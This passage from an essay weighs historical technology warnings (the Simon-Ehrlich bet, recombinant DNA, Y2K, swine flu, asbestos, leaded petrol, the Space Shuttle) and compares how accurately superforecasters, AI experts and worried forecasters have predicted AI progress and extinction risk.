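Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, expected shortages to correct themselves because when a material becomes expensive, people use less of it, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. In 1980 he and Ehrlich bet on this. In the account by HumanProgress, a website sympathetic to Simon, Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more after ten years, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The metals' real price had fallen by 36%, but the payment was more than $360 because it was in 1990 dollars, and prices in general had risen by more than half since 1980.

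*Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) replayed Simon and Ehrlich's bet on metal prices for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007, and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 bets. Many people have treated Simon's win in the actual bet, which ran from 1980 to 1990, as proof that scarcity is not a problem, but that decade was one of Ehrlich's 15 worst. HumanProgress then replayed the bet using the hours a blue-collar worker must work to buy the metals. Simon won 54.2% of those bets, and 69.9% after HumanProgress left out periods when the United States was at war.

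Neither side's percentages deserve much weight. The periods overlap so heavily that the 98 bets cover only about 11 separate decades. Ehrlich's 61% is therefore like getting about seven heads in 11 coin tosses, and a fair coin gives at least seven heads 27% of the time. Leaving out wars also favours Simon, since wars tend to raise the price of metals. A later analysis by Hannah Ritchie, summarised by Econlib, found that the winner changes from decade to decade. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, which leaves out tungsten, finds that by 2024 copper and chromium cost more in real terms than in 1980, while nickel and tin cost less.

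The bet was a poor test of the famine forecast that made Ehrlich famous, because metal prices could have risen without a famine or fallen during one. That forecast was wrong, and would have been wrong even if Ehrlich had won the bet.

### Alarms raised by insiders

Some of the best-known alarms about new technologies came from the people developing them, although critics are often outsiders. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put off the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, the California conference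 centre where AI researchers would gather in 2017, and agreed that most of the work could resume under strict containment.

The American government issued safety rules for genetic engineering research in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years. Laboratories around the world then did many of the experiments that scientists had wanted to postpone, and drug companies grew altered bacteria in large tanks to make insulin. No epidemic followed. Containment may have helped at first, but it can't explain decades of safety under looser rules, so the original fear was probably a false alarm. This record comes from ordinary research and manufacturing, so it is weak evidence about what someone could do with genetic engineering on purpose.

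Berg and the others warned against their own interests, since a pause delayed their research. That made them more believable, for the same reasons that apply to insiders at AI companies, but it didn't make them right. They also didn't claim that disaster was likely. A scientist who sees a 5% chance of an epidemic may reasonably ask for a pause, even though the pause will look needless afterwards 19 times out of 20.

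The millennium bug, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. The warnings came from programmers who knew the code and from consultants who earned money by fixing it. Some commentators made much more severe predictions, and the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70%. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures occurred in the new year.

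The Y2K bug was a real fault that programmers corrected in a great many systems, and it could do harm where they missed it. In early 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Yet Italy and other countries that started repairs late and did much less also had little trouble. They depended less on computers and benefited from corrected software that international suppliers had sent to everyone, but if the bug had been able to bring down whole economies, the least prepared countries should have shown some sign of it. Repairs probably explain why so few programs failed, but the prediction of a general collapse was probably a false alarm.

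edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* lists Y2K among possible false alarms for future study, which is a fair description of where the matter stands.

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes the 1976 alarm over swine flu, which health officials and scientists led. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Its appearance also fitted three popular ideas about influenza: that new strains appear late in one season and return in force the next, that major epidemics come every 11 years, and that deadly strains return after 60 or 70 years. President Ford's expert advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country.

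The doubters were mostly outsiders or lone dissenters. A member of the advisory committee suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. A consumer group called the plan alarmist, and two congressmen suspected that vaccine makers would profit. In Britain, researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

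Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter. Vaccination can't explain this, because only 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated and other countries had no such campaign. The government stopped the programme when it found that a rare nerve disease, sometimes fatal, was more common among vaccinated people. Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

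The officials' incentives probably mattered too. Ford said that he would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it. Officials expect to be blamed for the deaths if they ignore a pandemic, but to face only complaints about cost if they prepare for one that never comes. People who would be blamed for a disaster therefore have a reason to overstate its probability, even if they don't oppose the technology involved.

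### Reassurance before the harm

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee in London, read a report of the speech, which annoyed him. Within weeks he had thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split more. Twelve years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

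Rutherford had no product to sell, and he was right that the methods of 1933 for splitting atoms used far more energy than they released. He was wrong to treat the limits of known methods as limits on what anyone would discover. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was less sure in private, citing his advice to a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject. If so, the most famous mistake of this kind was partly due to reporting bias, because Rutherford sounded more certain in public than he was.

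The makers of asbestos had much more at stake. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 or ban asbestos completely until 1999. In 1935 the president of one American asbestos company wrote to another company's lawyer that they would be better off the less anyone said about asbestos. According to edie, the eventual toll includes hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

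Industry also paid for most of the expertise on leaded petrol. General Motors and Standard Oil began promoting lead as a fuel additive in the 1920s. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public too slowly for anyone to notice. For the next four decades the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, who maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless and ran a laboratory funded by lead and car companies. The main challenge came in 1965 from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had been measuring lead to date the Earth. Specialists polled in 1950 would have broadly agreed that leaded petrol was safe, but much of that agreement depended on industry money.

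The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies, describes many cases in which authorities ignored early warnings of harm, and even "loud and late" ones. Its editors chose cases in which things went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often warnings are right, but it is useful for showing how people explain warnings away.

### The Space Shuttle

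The Space Shuttle is unusually informative because several groups estimated the same risk and the Shuttle then flew many times. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 loss of *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

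NASA flew 135 Space Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, a rate of 1 in 68. The chance of exactly two losses was 24% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. This record was therefore about 260,000 times more likely if the engineers were right than if the managers were.

Feynman interviewed the engineers after *Challenger*, so they may have raised their estimates because of the accident. But the 110 later flights alone, with one loss, still shift the odds toward the engineers' estimate by a factor of more than 300. Surviving until 2100 would shift the odds toward the superforecasters' estimate of extinction, over the AI experts', by a factor of only 1.03.

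Feynman also collected four estimates for the main engines alone. No Shuttle was ever lost because of a main engine, so we can work out how likely that record was under each of them:

| Who estimated | Chance of failure per flight | Chance of no failure in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 | 98.7% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
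| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |

Estimates of the risk of shuttle engine failure were higher among people further removed from those responsible for selling or running the programme. The independent engineer's estimate, the highest, now looks somewhat too pessimistic, while the engines' record is consistent with all the others. But NASA kept improving the engines, so the risk in 1986 may have been higher than the full record suggests. Although the managers badly underestimated the risk to the whole vehicle, that doesn't mean the independent engineer was right about each part.

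Feynman described how the managers reached such confidence. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which were not designed to erode. Because the erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail, officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this with a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Each safe landing also made the next flight easier to approve, although it did not show that the next flight would be safe.

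The managers discounted good evidence from earlier rocket flights. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 of them and found that 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for mature designs. NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the chance was high or that it ought to be. He also left open whether the managers were fooling themselves or only the public, so the episode may involve both biased beliefs and biased reporting.

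### Restraint without a product to protect

Scientists with no product to sell can also understate a danger. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists have tended to do this, although sceptics often accuse them of alarmism. They cite studies in which some key features of global warming turned out worse than projected, particularly in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the science. Their examples include ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

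Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that it comes from scientific norms of restraint, scepticism and moderation. A dramatic result has to meet a higher standard than a dull one, so when the evidence is alarming, a field's public conclusions lag behind it. They acknowledge some errors in the other direction. Because they looked for examples of a tendency they already had in mind, their examples show that restraint can bias estimates downward, but not how often it does.

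Climate science is a useful comparison because activists and sceptics both put pressure on it, and because one might have expected concern about climate change to raise its official forecasts. Academic AI researchers share many of climate scientists' norms. Organisations that exist to reduce AI risk are less like a United Nations panel, whose conclusions have to satisfy many scientists and governments, so the finding about climate forecasts can't be applied to them.

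### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection contained only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. The agency later acknowledged this gap and tried to fill it with Hansen and Tickner's review, which extends *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

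Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups for cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found 88, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. To count as genuine, a case had to meet two conditions: a government had taken regulatory action, and later evidence had given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their verdicts were as follows:

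| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer; second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones; genetically modified organisms |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism; coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power; hair dyes |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
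| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu; saccharin; food irradiation; a corn disease |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. In publicity for the report, relayed by PreventionWeb, this finding was used to support the broader claim that a precautionary approach is "nearly always beneficial".

The figure of 4 in 88 can't show how often warnings are false, because it was drawn from a list of accusations of false alarm. Some of the critics who supplied the list also denied that global warming or ozone loss was a problem, so the low figure partly reflects how poor their accusations were. Estimating how often warnings are false would require a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

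The share of false alarms also depends on the definitions, and can range from 5% to about a third for the same list of cases. The four false alarms are 5% of all 88 cases but 13% of the 32 in which Hansen and Tickner decided whether the risk was real. The definitions exclude the 11 alarms on which no government acted, including the fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which was a false alarm by any ordinary standard and led some British parents to refuse the vaccine. Counting all 11 as false alarms would raise the share from 13% to 35%, but that is slightly too high because one of them concerns the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

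Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that Hansen and colleagues labelled uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. According to Cox, they sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements, and sometimes treated statistical associations as causes. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why they found so few false alarms. Their list gives Cox some support, since it counts monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally regard as safe, among the real risks. But the list can also understate risks. It classes mad cow disease and its human form as unsettled, although the human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

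Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. They also suggest why regulators might raise few false alarms. An agency that acknowledges a danger has to act, the remedy may hurt the economy, and the affected industry will probably resist. These reasons are plausible, but they apply to governments deciding on costly rules, whereas a forecaster, campaigner or author can raise an alarm without anyone's permission.

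Hansen and Tickner searched only for false alarms about environmental and health risks, so their list leaves out both Y2K and the population bomb. They found that the harm from false alarms was mainly economic, a conclusion that would be hard to defend if the list included the forced sterilisations prompted by fears of overpopulation.

### Boom and doom

A fairer comparison would follow optimists and pessimists from the same starting point. Philip Tetlock, who later helped run the 2022 tournament on existential risk, did something close to this in a study that began in the 1980s. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave probabilities for tens of thousands of possible outcomes, such as whether a country's economy would grow faster, slower or at the same rate, and Tetlock waited to see what happened.

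Some of the experts were "boomsters", who expected human ingenuity to overcome any shortage, and others were "doomsters", who thought the world was running out of resources. Neither this division nor the one between left and right made much difference to their accuracy. How they reasoned mattered more. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined many small ones and readily changed their minds. The big-idea experts did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they knew enough to construct a story for almost any prediction.

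This counts equally against the simple rules that pessimists are usually wrong and that optimists are complacent. It also suggests why public debate gives a poor impression of both sides. Ehrlich and Simon were entertaining because each reasoned from one powerful idea and defended it for decades.

Tetlock's questions mostly looked a few years ahead and dealt with ordinary political and economic change. Like the questions in the superforecasters' tournaments, they favoured people who expected little change. An expert whose big idea was right but whose timing was off by ten years would have scored badly. The results give us reason to distrust confident stories about AI in either direction, but they can't show how often a slow and unprecedented danger turns out to be real.

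### Why no base rate follows

We can't estimate what share of technological warnings come true by counting the cases people remember, because those cases aren't a representative sample. People remember Ehrlich because he was spectacularly wrong and asbestos because it killed so many people. Few remember a modest warning about a machine that somebody then quietly redesigned, or an engineer who correctly told a nervous customer that a product was safe.

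Preventive action further distorts the record. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, of which 40 are correct. Governments prevent the harm in 30 of those 40 cases, and also act on some of the 60 false warnings. Harm follows in only ten cases, so a historian who counts disasters will conclude that 10% of the warnings were right, rather than 40%. For example, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The worst damage never came, and critics later listed the warning as a false alarm. A historian who starts from disasters and looks back for ignored warnings will instead overestimate how often warnings are right, because somebody predicted almost every disaster.

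Most of these cases also concern limited harms. Asbestos and lead hurt people gradually over decades, and societies could eventually measure the damage and respond. Even after *Challenger*, the Shuttle's managers had a chance to correct their mistakes. How institutions handled such mistakes may be a poor guide to a danger where they couldn't recover from the first one.

Warnings of extinction pose a further problem, because nobody would survive to record one that came true. Imagine a thousand planets, each of which develops a technology with a 50% chance of killing everyone. On the 500 or so that survive, historians will truthfully write that every warning of extinction has been false. On another thousand planets, where the chance was one in a million, historians will write the same thing. Prophets of doom will therefore always have been wrong about extinction in the survivors' records, whatever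 risks the survivors ran.

This argument removes one piece of evidence that the risk of extinction is low, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. It also doesn't apply to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which would leave plenty of witnesses. The fact that no new technology has yet caused one is therefore some evidence that such disasters are unlikely.

Even if we ignore the problem of survivors, the answer depends on what we count. A standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record is:

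probability = (number of times it happened + 1) / (number of trials + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who counts ten earlier false warnings that a technology would end humanity gets 1/12, or 8%, well above the AI experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI. Someone who includes religious prophecies, comets and computer bugs might count 250 and get 0.4%, almost the same as the superforecasters' median. People who say they are only following the base rate have therefore made most of their judgement by choosing which warnings to count.

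### Who has a stake

The cases are more useful for comparing people than for estimating risk. People who profited from a technology or had built their careers on it tended to understate its dangers when outsiders had to rely on them for information. The asbestos and lead companies understated the dangers for decades, and NASA's managers understated them by a factor of about a thousand. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes similar resistance to precaution from "vested interests" who expect short-term costs and from scientists who wait for very strong evidence.

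But we know about these companies because their products turned out to be dangerous. Companies also said that saccharin, irradiated food and the MMR vaccine were safe, and as far as anyone can tell they were right. If manufacturers reassure the public 98% of the time when a product is safe and 90% of the time when it is dangerous, their reassurance multiplies the odds of danger by 0.92, which makes it very weak evidence of safety and no evidence of danger. The asbestos case is therefore a reason to disregard AI companies' reassurance about their own systems, but not a reason to think that those systems are deadly.

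Outside critics have no general advantage in judging risk. Yandell Henderson was right about lead, and the consumer group was right about swine flu, but Ehrlich was badly wrong about food. Henderson knew how the body absorbs poisons, while Ehrlich was an entomologist making predictions about agriculture. The Shuttle's engineers were perhaps in the best position, because they worked closely with the hardware and did not have to defend the programme to Congress. Their nearest equivalents at an AI company are the technical staff who test its systems, especially when they are judging systems that already exist.

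AI also lacks the usual division between a calm industry and worried outsiders. The chief executive of an AI company has put the chance of a global catastrophe at 25%, which no asbestos company's chief executive did. The closest precedent for researchers and executives who warn about their own work is recombinant DNA, where the warnings were sincere, involved some sacrifice by the speakers and were probably mistaken. One precedent isn't enough to show that such warnings are usually mistaken.

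The false alarms were often right about the underlying problem. The population was growing fast, the programs did contain the bug, and the virus at Fort Dix was new. The forecasts went wrong at a later step, when they predicted that the problem would become a general disaster. Farmers adopted better seeds, programmers repaired code, and the virus did not spread. The concerned and sceptical participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also disagreed about such later steps, including how well society would respond to dangerous AI.

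People adapted quickly when those who could fix the problem gained by fixing it. A farmer who grew more food could sell it, and a bank that repaired its software kept its customers. But asbestos makers gained by continuing production while their workers bore the harm, and the response took a century. AI companies have good commercial reasons to fix systems that annoy or rob their customers, but much weaker reasons to slow down over a danger that would fall on everybody, especially while their competitors keep going.

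## How accurate each group has been about AI so far

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened. They concern test scores, company revenue and mathematics, so they can't settle who is right about catastrophe, but they show which groups anticipated AI's progress.

### The tournament's short-range questions

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions and found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Excluding the public, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

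Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
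| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the true outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the record would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved in general. If they should count as a single result, the record favours the experts' view by only somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

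The experts did better on AI because they expected more change, but this made them less accurate on other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have done well on AI and badly on hydrogen, so the AI results alone can't show that the experts had better judgement.

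Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

### Short-range accuracy and long-run risk

The institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had also given the lowest estimates of extinction, we would have had a reason to trust low estimates.

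This undermines a common argument for the superforecasters' figure, that people who forecast well see little danger. It equally undermines the claim that the people who best understood the near future were the most worried.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, however. Even if all 169 participants had answered everything, a correlation in a sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. A score from 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks correlations:

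observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score × reliability of the risk estimate)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. If it is 0.3 for the accuracy scores and 0.9 for the risk estimates, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.13, which the institute couldn't have distinguished from zero. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.31, which would probably have been detectable. So the result is good evidence against a strong relationship but provides little evidence about a modest one. The accuracy score also combines forecasts about AI with forecasts about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and skill at forecasting AI might matter more for judging AI risk.

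More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If it happens, the odds favouring the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' will rise ninefold, whereas if it doesn't, the odds favouring the superforecasters' will rise by only about 9%.

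### Forecasts since the tournament

Superforecasters have since come to expect AGI much sooner. After the tournament they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* In the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median date of 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. The comparison is rough because the 2022 definition required cheap AI that could replace all human labour, while LEAP's covers only non-physical work and depends on whether most panellists agree that AGI has arrived.

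Firmer evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which compares answers that 264 panellists gave to the same question in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between them. Superforecasters now forecast slightly earlier dates for AI progress than experts do. Their median year for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, compared with the experts' 2030.

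Even the revised forecasts soon seemed to underestimate the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median expert and superforecaster expected that by the end of 2026 the longest software tasks AI could complete at that success rate would take a human about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing growth have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters reacted too weakly to new evidence each time, although a few large surprises that affected all the forecasts could produce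 the same pattern.

AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016, 352 of them forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that overall they had got the pace "just right". Their more recent forecasts about mathematics were much worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

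LEAP's experts had been less sceptical. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 6% a year, so by their estimate the early date was surprising but not absurd. Todd, who is more optimistic about AI's abilities than most forecasters, had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted fast progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

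Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by various groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Events that the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. So the people with the strongest financial reasons to talk up AI were close to right about its pace. They could also see unreleased systems, which may have helped their accuracy more than their incentives hurt it.

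Todd's method somewhat exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress, because some of the forecasts weren't yet due. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, which was clearly too low once the figure reached $100 billion in July. A forecast that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until the deadline, and Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out to be too high. Still, the error on some questions was too large for this difference in timing to explain. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

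Most cautious forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Dario Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment covered a period of up to five years, which has not yet ended.

### The record of the alarmed

Judging worried people's forecasts fairly requires forecasts they made before the outcome was known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses such forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than humans would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030.

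In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grade their own forecast, another from people worried about AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two and a half years. They first estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised the estimate to 75%. At that rate, a development the scenario placed a year away would take 16 months.

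| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem, 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |
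| *AI 2027*: score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Todd |

These worried forecasters were fairly accurate about what AI could do and made errors in both directions. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, which suggests they don't believe every inflated claim about AI, but they overestimated how much the public would share their concern. The forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

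The best-known criticism of a worried person's record concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and now thinks AI is almost certain to kill everyone. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects some of his earlier forecasts. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would by default lead to human extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers having a deep insight and writing an AI in a basement, with little computing power, whose abilities would then grow explosively. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the argument would suggest, though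 Hanson also praised a hand-coded AI project that now looks like a dead end.

Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence and that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other people who have thought hard about AI risk. Garfinkel still puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

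Garfinkel acknowledges that the examples are cherry-picked. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that anyone who develops new ideas will make such mistakes, while people who never say anything bold have no record to criticize. Ngo also pointed out that many people in the field had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas is different from assigning the right probabilities to them. Garfinkel later conceded that the post had not done enough to support its conclusion about deference, but stood by the nanotechnology example because few 20-year-olds spend years trying to prevent an extinction they expect within a decade.

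Garfinkel's reply seems right about probabilities, since someone can be the first to notice a danger and still be a poor guide to whether its chance is 5% or 99%. But Yudkowsky's failed forecasts were about what technology would arrive and when. The nanotechnology he feared didn't appear, so nobody learned whether it would have killed everyone. His early record is evidence of overconfidence and of expecting powerful technology too soon, but only indirect evidence about how dangerous that technology would be.

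By contrast, GPT-2 already existed when people warned about it, but the harm they feared didn't follow. In February 2019 OpenAI announced this language model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had already published their own copy in August, so withholding the model can't explain much of why so little misuse was seen.

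OpenAI's warning that GPT-2 could cause serious harm looks like a false alarm, although the company had said it was unsure whether withholding the model was right. OpenAI was correct about where the technology was heading. Language models soon wrote far more convincing text, and people have used them for the purposes OpenAI described. The warning concerned misuse such as spam, not extinction, so the mistake about GPT-2 is poor evidence against today's warnings of extinction, which are a much larger claim.

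### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

Many people draw the conclusion that superforecasters underestimated AI progress and must therefore be underestimating the risk. To check this, we can split the probability of catastrophe into parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if powerful AI) + P(no powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if no powerful AI)

Benchmarks, revenue and mathematical proofs are mainly evidence about how likely powerful AI is, and provide little evidence about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it arrives. That risk depends on the systems' goals, whether people can control them and how society responds.

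Tournament participants estimated some of these quantities in a survey afterwards, as Hadshar reports. The superforecasters who took part had a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Combined with their 13% chance of AGI by 2070, these figures imply a risk of about 0.11% without it. Suppose they now raise their chance of AGI by 2070 to 60% and change nothing else. Their estimate of extinction becomes:

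0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 0.11% ≈ 0.64%

This nearly triples the superforecasters' original figure, but it is still less than a third of the 2% that AI experts in the same survey gave before assuming anything about AGI. Certainty about AGI would raise the superforecasters' estimate only to 1% and the experts' to 6%.

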